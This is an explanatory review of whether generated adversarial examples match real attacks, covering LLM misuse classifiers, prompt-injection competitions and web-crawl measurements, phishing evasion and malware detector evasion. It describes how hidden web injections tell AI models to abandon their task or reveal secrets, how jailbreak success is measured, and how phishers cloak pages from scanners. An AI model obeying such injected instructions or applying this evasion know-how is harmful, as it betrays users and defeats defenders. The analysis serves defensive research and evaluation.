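# Do synthetic adversarial examples cover the attacks that real adversaries mount?

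## Synthetic attacks, real attacks and what coverage means

Machine-learning filters check email for spam, files for malware and videos for fakery, and they also screen the requests that people type into AI models. Developers need examples of attacks to train and test these filters, but real ones are slow and costly to collect, so developers make their own. A synthetic attack is an attack input that an algorithm or a model makes for training or testing a defence. Developers can generate as many of these as their computing time allows, but the inputs may not closely match what attackers do. A filter can block nearly everything its developers generated and still miss an attack that a real adversary tries later.

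Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on generated attacks in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained filters to stop people extracting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers started from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model without refusal training write requests and answers across that list. To improve the "diversity and coverage" of the result, they added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse). They also used automated red-teaming, in which a program or model searches for inputs that make a system fail. In this case, a model read descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and composed new attacks.

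By late 2026, shortcomings in misuse filters were delaying product releases. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

### Where attacks come from

An input that fools a model is usually called an "adversarial example", but definitions differ. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Most research of that period dealt only with tiny changes to images that the model had classified correctly. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes so small. For example, people who illegally stream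 a pay-per-view boxing match get past copyright detectors by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, still use a narrower definition, a "modified testing sample". The broad definition is more useful for comparing generated attacks with real ones, because an attacker may write the whole input from scratch.

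Besides synthetic attacks, defenders can draw on human red-team attacks and attacks in the wild. A human red-team attack is written by a person who was invited or paid to test a system. An attack in the wild appears in actual use and is made by someone pursuing their own ends. For example, a shopkeeper might hide text in a web page so that AI assistants will recommend the shop. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an AI agent reads in order to redirect the agent.

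Research papers often call human red-team attacks "real" because a person wrote them, but they are only a stand-in for attacks by real adversaries. The conditions can differ widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. Each participant could read the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which harmful action to trigger. Someone attacking a stranger's email assistant has neither advantage, and would first have to find out which tools the assistant has and how it labels messages. The participants, however, had only one turn, so they could not adjust an attack to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability,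 not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

The mix of entries is also specific to the event. A few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results, and one participant contributed a family of 63 near-identical successful attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Prize rules also influence which attacks people submit. The competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, but a fraudster has no reason to care about brevity. An earlier contest, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes, used agents with simulated tools and split $171,800 according to how many breaks participants achieved and how fast. Organisers have been making these events somewhat more realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeat rounds of the injection competition up to August 2026 and a public bounty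 for injections against agent software in production. Participants in the bounty attack real targets, though they still work for prizes.

Competition entries still have some value as evidence. *StealthCup* (2025) describes a hacking contest in which participants tried to stay hidden from intrusion detectors. It found substantial overlap between the techniques they used and those in a US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against American infrastructure. Some of the campaign's reconnaissance had no counterpart in the contest, because the contest network gave participants no reason to do it. But the comparison covered only one campaign, and an overlap in techniques doesn't show how often each side used them.

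### Three meanings of "cover"

"Covers real attacks" can mean that a synthetic set contains the same kinds of attack, that it contains them in the same proportions, or that training on it stops real attacks. People easily confuse these meanings, and a set can satisfy one without satisfying another.

For kinds of attack, the measure is

coverage = Σₛ P(s) × 1[Q(s) ≥ t]

Here s runs over the kinds of attack, P(s) is the share of real attacks that belong to kind s, and Q(s) is that kind's share of the synthetic set. The bracketed term equals 1 if Q(s) is at least a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The threshold excludes kinds that are too rare in the synthetic set for a filter to learn from, such as one that appears once in a million examples. Coverage is therefore the share of real attacks whose kind makes up at least t of the synthetic set.

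Suppose real attacks fall into four kinds, and a generator makes only A and B, in equal numbers.

| Kind | Share of real attacks | Share of synthetic set | Covered (t = 1%) | Share of real attacks next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | yes | 0% |
| B | 20% | 50% | yes | 0% |
| C | 9% | 0% | no | 90% |
| D | 1% | 0% | no | 10% |

Coverage is 70 + 20 = 90 per cent of attacks. Counting kinds of attack instead gives two out of four, or 50 per cent. Both figures are correct, so either one tells the reader very little unless the developer says what was counted. C and D are blind spots, which are kinds of real attack that the synthetic set lacks and that the defence therefore tends to miss.

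Suppose the developer now trains on this set and the filter blocks every A and B. Attackers who keep going have to use C or D. The last column assumes that they split between the two as before, but coverage of the next period's attacks is zero however they split, because P has changed and the synthetic set has not. Gilmer and colleagues gave the general reason. If attackers follow a procedure that ignores the defender's model, their inputs come from a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. Once the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to match. How fast attackers move depends on how difficult or expensive it is to switch, so 90 per cent coverage may be adequate in one field and close to useless in another.

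The result also depends on how attacks are divided into kinds. Dziemian and colleagues had a model label the strategies in every competition submission, grouped the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and then reduced these to 27 strategies. A generator could plausibly cover all 27 strategies and still miss hundreds of the clusters.

Coverage also depends on whether phases or whole scenarios are counted. *AEGIS* (2026) used a language model to generate intrusion scenarios for cyber-defence exercises, and compared two of them with two written by people. The generated scenarios covered six of the seven standard phases of an intrusion, or 86 per cent. Both human scenarios included the missing phase, in which intruders plant something that lets them keep their access, so the generator could not fully reproduce either of them.

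Proportions matter most when the synthetic set is used as a test. If the generator produces all four kinds at 25 per cent each, coverage rises to 100 per cent. If the filter catches 99 per cent of A, 95 of B, 50 of C and 10 of D, it misses 36.5 per cent of attacks on this evenly mixed test set but 7.1 per cent on the real mix. The test set therefore overstates the failure rate fivefold, even though it contains every kind of attack. A set with too large a share of the easy kinds would understate the failure rate.

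A defender ultimately wants to know whether training on a set of synthetic attacks stops real ones. The kinds of attack in the set and their proportions don't answer that. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, using a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers had written sentences to fool such models in three successive rounds. Sinha and colleagues started with a classifier trained on the round-one attacks, added various synthetic attacks to its training, and measured its accuracy on the later rounds. Training a model on attack inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly is called adversarial training.

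The starting classifier got 32.5 per cent of the round-two examples right. Adding attacks from TextFooler, a program that swaps influential words for near-synonyms, to its training data lowered accuracy to 27.9 per cent, while adding attacks from a generator that had learned to imitate the round-one humans raised it to 43.4 per cent. On round three, TextFooler made almost no difference (29.4 to 30.3 per cent), while the generator raised accuracy to 39.9 per cent.

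Neither similarity to the round-two attacks nor success at fooling the starting classifier predicted these results. By a standard measure of similarity between collections of text, TextFooler's output was closer to the round-two attacks than a simpler imitator's was, yet the simpler imitator raised round-two accuracy to 39.1 per cent. TextFooler's attacks also fooled the starting classifier 98 per cent of the time, more often than any other set did.

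The study used models that are small by today's standards. Its "future" attacks already existed before the classifiers were retrained, so nobody had a chance to attack the retrained versions. Sharma and colleagues later ran that harder test, inviting 405 people to attack their filters and offering up to $15,000. They estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Participants extracted some harmful information, but no one found a method that drew answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Like the successful generators in Sinha's experiment, those used by Sharma and colleagues worked from what human attackers had already done.

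### Observation bias

The formula depends on P, which nobody observes directly. Defenders see only the attacks that somebody detected or reported, and the resulting distortion is called observation bias.

*AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 post by researchers at Google, describes a search for prompt injections on the public web. The researchers scanned Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot, for popular injection phrases. They had a model judge whether each hit was a genuine attempt or something else, such as a blog post about the subject, and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was unsophisticated: pranks, attempts to steer search results, and people experimenting. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers acknowledged that the method "might miss uncommon signatures"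 and that the archive leaves out most social media. Injections on the web may well be mostly unsophisticated, but a search for known phrases would have produced much the same results if a few careful attackers had also been at work using other wording.

If defenders in the four-kind example notice 90 per cent of A and B attacks but only 10 per cent of C and D attacks, their records will consist almost entirely of A and B. Coverage calculated from those records is about 99 per cent instead of the true 90. The bias overstates the synthetic set's coverage whenever the same knowledge went into both the generator and the detector, as is normal. Statistical methods can correct for part of this bias, given some assumptions about the attacks that went unseen.

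### Measures of success and failure

Most filters give each input a score and block those above a threshold. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that get through at the chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces this rate but also blocks more harmless inputs. Researchers use AUC, the area under the ROC curve, to compare filters without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

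AUC averages over attacks, so it can hide a filter's failure on some of them. A filter that detects A and B perfectly but guesses on C and D has an AUC of 0.95 on the real mix, which drops to 0.5 if attackers switch entirely to C and D.

Attack success rate needs the most care because the term is used for different quantities. In the injection competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one successful attack for 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours they tried to induce in it, or 35.1 per cent. The rate per attempt is useful for judging the risk from a single passing attacker, while the share of behaviours induced at least once is more relevant to a patient attacker who keeps trying.

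Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a jailbreak method can look far stronger than an equally good rival just because it gets more tries. One published comparison in effect gave one method 392 tries at each harmful request and the other method only one. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues want every success rate to be reported with a stated distribution of attackers' goals, because a rate measured on an arbitrary list of requests is little guide to the rate on any other list.

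The judge, usually another model that decides whether an attack worked, adds its own errors. In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. But it errs towards "success" on one system and towards "failure" on the other, so the measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent.

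## Why most attacks seen in the wild are simple

Much of the research on adversarial examples uses attacks computed from a model's gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's score would change if one part of the input changed slightly, so an attacker can use it to quickly find an input that the model gets wrong. Computing it directly requires access to the model's internal weights, called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs, see the outputs and search by trial and error. The attacks that defenders catch seldom show signs of either method. Phishers blur a logo or leave out a login form, and people who plant prompt injections often paste in a stock phrase. A synthetic set built with gradients can miss these attacks while containing thousands that nobody has tried on a real target.

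### The cheapest method that works

People who attack for money weigh a method's cost against what it brings in. Suppose a phisher, someone who builds fake login pages to steal passwords, earns $100 for every page that gets past a filter. Blurring the logo costs $50 in working time and gets 30 per cent of pages through. An optimised attack gets 90 per cent through but costs $5,000 to develop. On n pages, the blurred logo earns 30n − 50 dollars and the optimised attack earns 90n − 5,000, so the optimised attack earns more only if the phisher plans at least 83 pages.

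If the defender trains the filter on blurred logos until only 1 per cent get through, the break-even point drops to 56 pages, and optimisation becomes worthwhile for some phishers who previously had no reason to use it. The break-even point would drop much further if somebody gave the attack tool away, since nearly all of the tool's cost is development. Today's attacks are therefore simple partly because of today's filters, and attackers may turn to more complex methods once the simple ones stop working.

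The mathematics may be the smaller part of that development cost. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes a practitioner who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with "no obvious watermarks".

### How phishers get past detectors

Apruzzese and colleagues wrote their position paper after a 2022 seminar where attendees from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The six authors, some of whom worked at Meta and Norton, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They found no evidence that anyone had used gradients in any of the incidents.

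They then asked a security company for data from a working phishing detector that used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to review. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Two researchers examined 100 of the others and tried to infer what the phisher had done. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts. The most common tactics were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name, and 13 had no logo. The full counts add up to 147, so some pages combined more than one tactic.

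One hundred pages from one company is a small sample, and it favours crude attacks because it was drawn from pages the detector was uncertain about, which still had something suspicious on them. A well-optimised page would score as clearly harmless and might never reach an expert. (Yuan and colleagues call the 9,000 pages false negatives, but Apruzzese and colleagues describe them only as uncertain.) The researchers also could not tell whether a phisher had meant to evade detection, since a blurred logo may just be a bad copy. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that "we cannot prove it (yet)" when discussing whether real attackers compute gradients.

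A much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024), found similar tactics. It drew on 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 to test seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. All seven did worse than their developers had reported. Six of them together missed 38.6 per cent of the pages that imitated brands they had learned. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and found recoloured logos, missing logos and pages without a login form. One of the detectors, PhishIntention, looks for a login form before it flags a page. About half the pages in a 4,190-page sample had none, and PhishIntention caught 49 per cent of the whole sample.

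Other failures had little to do with evasion. Phishpedia, another of the detectors, compares logos with a stored list. Adding more versions of the same brands' logos to that list raised its detection rate from 74.5 to 88.0 per cent, so a defender with this problem needs an up-to-date list more than adversarial training.

A phishing page also has to fool a person, which rules out many changes that would fool a model. Yuan and colleagues showed phishing pages to 470 people, half of whom saw pages that had evaded a detector. Participants spotted more than 80 per cent of the laboratory-made pages with random typos, which had got past the researchers' own detector. They also spotted the evasive pages from July 2022 more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Evading a detector can therefore mean fewer victims, and a synthetic attack tested only against a detector may be useless to a criminal.

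Some phishers block the scanner instead of altering the page. *Inside a Phisher's Mind* examined phishing kits (ready-made packages for setting up fake sites) from 2016 and 2017 and describes server rules that filter out visits from the security community, so a detector may never receive the page. This filtering also distorts the data that researchers collect. Ji and colleagues could load only 6.1 million of 15.7 million reported addresses. They attribute the losses to server shutdowns and network errors, but any page whose server blocked their crawler would also be missing.

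A more recent study, *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025), reports that sophisticated evasion is on the rise. It examined messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer in place. To analyse them, Boulila and colleagues had to build their own system to get around cloaking, in which a site shows scanners something harmless. Because the sample contains only these messages, it can't show how common they are among all phishing, but it does show what gets through to employees.

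### Layers of defence and missing feedback

The position paper also describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not learn which part caught a message, or even that a model was involved. Trial-and-error search needs this feedback. A researcher who attacks only the final model skips most of the defenses a spammer has to get past. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already noted that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

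In their third case study, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past black-box detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. These were human red-team attacks. A criminal would probably care more about time than queries, and might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Research papers rarely account for time. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

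*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't query and whose input features depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, so it is not independent evidence for that claim.

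*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This method resembles the gradient attack except in how it picks candidates, so synthetic attacks made with gradients might still resemble the attacks it produces. But the attacker needs enough feedback to know which change was best.

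### How much access attackers have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared researchers' assumptions about attackers' access with industrial practice. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in companies. Only 4.1 per cent described a system that gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which white-box evasion requires. A larger share, 34.6 per cent, described a system that let outsiders submit inputs, with or without access to the model.

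They also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners whose system allows this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
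| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but few practitioners reported a limit in that range. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows more, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. About 24 per cent of respondents allowed at least 1,000, which is enough for ten of the eleven attacks. Similarly, most papers on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, assumed control of 10 to 30 per cent of the data, but fewer than 11 per cent of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues nevertheless found some systems that met the assumptions of each of the six kinds of attack they studied, so none of the six is purely academic.

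Being able to query a model doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Papers on black-box attacks against image classifiers report success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, tried such attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than the papers had suggested.

The survey applies less well to today's language models. Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and a public chatbot belongs near the unlimited end of the table. Anyone can compute gradients on a model whose weights are free to download. If attacks on language models are also simple, limited access can't be the main reason for their simplicity.

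### Prompt injections on the public web

Anyone who can publish a web page can try an indirect prompt injection, without knowing which model will read it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, covering 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They collected typical injection phrases from earlier papers and reports and varied the wording to produce 3,963 search phrases. The search found 27,860 candidates, many of them tutorials or news stories about prompt injection. A partly manual check left 12,075 confirmed instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, supplied another 3,312 instances, for a total of 15,387.

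The instances were highly repetitive. Grouping them by wording gave 363 templates, of which 54 accounted for 95 per cent of instances. Some 99 per cent contained an explicit instruction for the model to drop its current task, and 43 per cent included jailbreak-style language. About 87 per cent were invisible to human visitors, often because the site put them in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. The injections also tended to stay in place. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained one then.

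Repetition across pages can make the attackers look more alike than they are, because a single setting on one large site can add more instances to the totals than hundreds of separate authors. Of the ten most common templates, five appeared on only one or two hosts each, yet together they made up 28 per cent of all instances. Another template appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those affected, but accounted for only 7 per cent of instances.

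Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by apparent aim. Some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
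| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

The researchers tested 100 different injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They presented each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. Models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials (1.6 per cent). The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models that received the page as plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9 per cent for plain text and 1.1 per cent for HTML, probably because the HTML code shows that a passage is hidden. For raw server responses it was only 0.2 per cent, but in about a quarter of those trials the model produced no usable answer, mostly because the input was too long. The two closed models, one of which was GPT-5.4, complied in 5 of 800 trials.

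These figures are all success rates per attempt, and summarising a page is a limited test. An agent that can send email or make purchases might be easier or harder to redirect, and a successful injection could do far more damage. Still, the people who wrote these injections had free access to the medium and mostly used methods that usually fail against current models.

### Who counts as an adversary

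Site operators had placed 9,731 of the 12,075 instances in the Common Crawl part, or 80.6 per cent. Another 17.6 per cent came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements, and 1.8 per cent from users leaving comments and the like. This is far from the usual picture of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions on someone else's site. Many operators seem to have wanted to keep AI companies from copying their pages. Khodayari and colleagues class such injections as defensive, along with those meant to expose bots.

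All of these instances meet the definition of an attack in the wild, because the people who wrote them were pursuing their own ends against somebody else's system. A company that scrapes the web for training data would want to detect all of them. The developer of a shopping assistant has more reason to worry about the 1,040 instances that promote content or products, and site operators may well have written those too. Excluding everything written by site operators would therefore remove some attacks on users but keep a job advertisement with a trap for automated applicants.

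The proportions that a synthetic set should match depend on this choice and on whether one counts instances or hosts. User contributions, for example, make up 1.8 per cent of the Common Crawl instances but appear on 28 per cent of the affected hosts.

### What a search for known phrases can find

The finding that 99 per cent of injections use direct override is weaker evidence than it appears. Many of the search phrases were themselves commands to disregard earlier instructions, so the search was bound to return mostly overrides. An injection that reads like an ordinary step in the task, or like a factual statement on the page, might contain none of the 3,963 phrases. Suppose direct overrides and other injections were equally common. If the search caught 90 per cent of the overrides and 1 per cent of the others, about 99 per cent of its results would be overrides. The search may also have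 found few templates because it missed injections that used different ones.

Khodayari and colleagues present their count as a lower bound, noting that their search could miss disguised or non-English injections and did not cover images. A site could also show its injection only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page. Google's scan of the same archive also relied on known phrases, so its similar result does little to show that few injections were missed. Khodayari and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which the security company Palo Alto Networks describes dynamic and obfuscated injections from its own internet data. More elaborate injections are already in use, but neither Google nor Palo Alto Networks estimated how common injections are on the web as a whole.

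### How much robustness is worth paying for

If most attacks are simple, most applications may need no special robustness against complex ones. *A No-Defense Defense* takes roughly this view of intrusion detection, and considers that most defences against gradient attacks bring too little benefit for the resources they require. Apruzzese and colleagues are more moderate. They want developers to address the most likely threats first, and they see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. For a phishing filter, that would mean collecting new logos and failed detections before training on optimised noise.

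The most common attacks may not do the most harm. If a service faces 10,000 simple attacks a year and 1 per cent of them succeed, costing $100 each, the expected loss is $10,000. One capable attacker with a 50 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage adds $500,000 to that expected loss. That attacker accounts for 0.01 per cent of the attacks and 98 per cent of the expected loss.

The web measurement may contain a case of this kind. The 13 attempts to extract secrets or hidden instructions make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, but they mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and internal systems. A developer who built a synthetic set with the same proportions would include almost no attempts like these.

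Developers can allow for this by weighting each kind of attack in the coverage formula by its share of expected losses instead of its share of attacks. For the imaginary service, a synthetic set containing only the simple attacks would cover 99.99 per cent of attacks but 2 per cent of expected losses. Losses are much harder to estimate than attacks are to count, because the estimate depends on attackers who may not have appeared yet. The count may be good enough for a product whose worst failure is a bad summary, but it is a poor guide for filters like Anthropic's, which exist to stop a few people from getting help with weapons.

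## Generated malware variants and the files that evade antivirus

Changing a single byte can keep a program from starting, whereas a phishing page still works with a blurred logo. Researchers who generate malware variants have often avoided this problem by leaving the program alone and changing only the numbers that a detector computes from it. This makes it quick to generate attacks in bulk, but many of them match no file that could exist, so a detector trained on them may learn to stop attacks that nobody could carry out.

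### From files to features

Most malware detectors that use machine learning work on a list of numbers, called features, that a program extracts from each file. A feature might be the file's size, or a 1 or 0 for whether an Android app asks to send text messages. The feature space is the set of all possible lists, and the problem space is the set of actual files. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues write the conversion as a function φ, so a file z has the features x = φ(z).

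This function is hard to reverse. Several files can share the same features, and many lists of features belong to no file. For example, a detector of malicious network traffic might use the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. An attack that changes only the total produces an impossible record, because the total has to equal the product of the other two. In an Android app, an attacker can usually switch a feature from 0 to 1 by adding code, but switching it from 1 to 0 may mean deleting something the malware needs. The function also usually has no gradient, so an attacker can't trace the detector's score back to the parts of the file that should change. Images are much easier to attack because the attacker can set each pixel directly.

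Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) formulate the attacker's objective in three ways in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*.

| Attack | Objective |
|---|---|
| Feature space, unconstrained | Minimise D(x, x′) such that H(x′) = t |
| Feature space, constrained | Minimise D(x, x′) such that H(x′) = t and x′ satisfies Ω |
| Problem space | Minimise the length of T such that H(φ(T(z))) = t and T(z) satisfies γ |

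H is the classifier, t is the label the attacker wants (here "harmless"), and D measures the distance between the original features x and the altered features x′. Ω is a set of rules about features, such as the one relating total bytes to connections. T is a sequence of changes to the file itself, and γ is a set of rules the changed file must satisfy. Only the third objective guarantees that the attacker ends up with a file.

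Changing one feature of a file often changes others. Suppose a detector adds up weights and flags any app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores 1.0. Adding a feature worth −1.5, such as calendar use, would lower the score to −0.5, so a feature-space attack would succeed. But to use the calendar, the app also needs a permission worth 0.4 and a library worth 0.3, so its real score is 0.2 and the detector still flags it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. An attacker can seldom calculate them in advance, and they can raise or lower the score.

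### What makes an attack realistic

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically with the means available, which may allow adding code but not removing it. The changed file must still do what the original did, which researchers check with tests because no general method can prove that two programs behave identically. The file must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the changes must survive any processing before the classifier, such as the removal of unused code.

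Several earlier attacks fail at least one condition. One added permissions to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists what the app may do, but a defender could strip out any permission the app never uses. Another left traces that simple checks could find without machine learning. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore built an attack that copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. It generated thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes each on average, and evaded both DREBIN, a well-known Android detector, and a hardened version of it.

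All four conditions concern the file, so meeting them shows that an attacker could use it but not that any attacker would. The attack on DREBIN assumed complete knowledge of the detector, which criminals seldom have. A synthetic set could meet every condition and still cover none of the attacks in use.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists that obeys the constraints Ω. A detector that withstood every such feature-space attack would therefore withstand every real one. Training on feature-space examples, which are easy to generate, falls short of this because it uses only a sample of the possible attacks and usually limits them to a small distance from the original. Real attackers have no such limit, since they can add a lot of harmless code to a file without breaking it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*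 (2025) criticises some mathematical guarantees of robustness because they hold only for small changes, which is unrealistic for malware. It relies instead on monotonic detectors, in which added features can never lower the suspicion score. Padding a file with harmless code therefore doesn't help an attacker evade such a detector, even if no one generated that attack for training.

### Training on attacks that could not exist

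Realistic attacks are slow to generate. In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 45.3 seconds on average to produce one working malware variant, but only 0.002 seconds to alter its features. At those speeds, producing 1,500 working variants takes about 19 hours, while altering features 1,500 times takes three seconds. The team tested whether training on the quickly generated examples would protect a classifier against the realistic ones, using text, botnet traffic (the communications of hijacked computers) and Windows malware.

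For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells influential words. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4 per cent of its successful attacks but 7.3 per cent of those from TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program that Sinha and colleagues also used. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a small language model separately on examples from each attack, then tested it against TextFooler and PWWS, another synonym attack.

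For botnets, the unrealistic attack was PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeatedly makes small changes to the features along the gradient while staying within a set distance of the original. None of its examples satisfied the constraints on network traffic. The realistic attack, FENCE, also changes features but adjusts related ones together, so that real traffic could produce the resulting values.

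For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which changes Windows programs, runs the variants in an isolated environment to check that they work, and keeps the most promising ones for further changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared it with PGD and with MoEvA2, a feature-space search, run both with and without constraints.

The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of attack examples that the classifier labelled correctly. The malware row uses PGD as the unrealistic attack.

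| Data | Test attack | No attack training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News articles | PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

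Training on impossible traffic generated with PGD stopped every FENCE attack, though the paper's text gives slightly lower botnet figures than its table. It also did less harm to ordinary detection than training on FENCE itself. On Virut, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD and to 0.72 with FENCE. For text, training on misspellings gave between a third and a little over half of the improvement that TextFooler gave. For malware, PGD added 0.6 percentage points to robust accuracy, while both versions of MoEvA2 slightly lowered it, to 75.8 per cent with constraints and 75.4 without, so obeying known rules about features was not enough to improve robustness.

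Increasing the number of unrealistic examples didn't help either. Quadrupling the number of misspelling attacks never brought the text models up to the level TextFooler had reached, and going from 1,500 to 6,000 feature-space malware examples changed almost nothing. A developer can therefore use a small batch to test whether unrealistic examples are useful, because if it has no effect, a larger one is unlikely to help.

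The malware comparison favours AIMED because AIMED supplied both the training and the test examples. The text comparison is fairer because no model trained on PWWS. The malware detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the PGD examples on a neural network instead. That substitution may explain some of PGD's failure, although MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients and did no better.

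### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the two kinds of attack move an example. Direction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Aggressiveness is the length of the movement relative to a natural yardstick:

aggressiveness = D(x, x′) / D(x, xₙₙ)

Here xₙₙ is the nearest original example that the classifier correctly places in the attacker's target class. A malware file with an aggressiveness of 1 has moved a distance equal to its original distance from the nearest such harmless file, though not necessarily towards that file.

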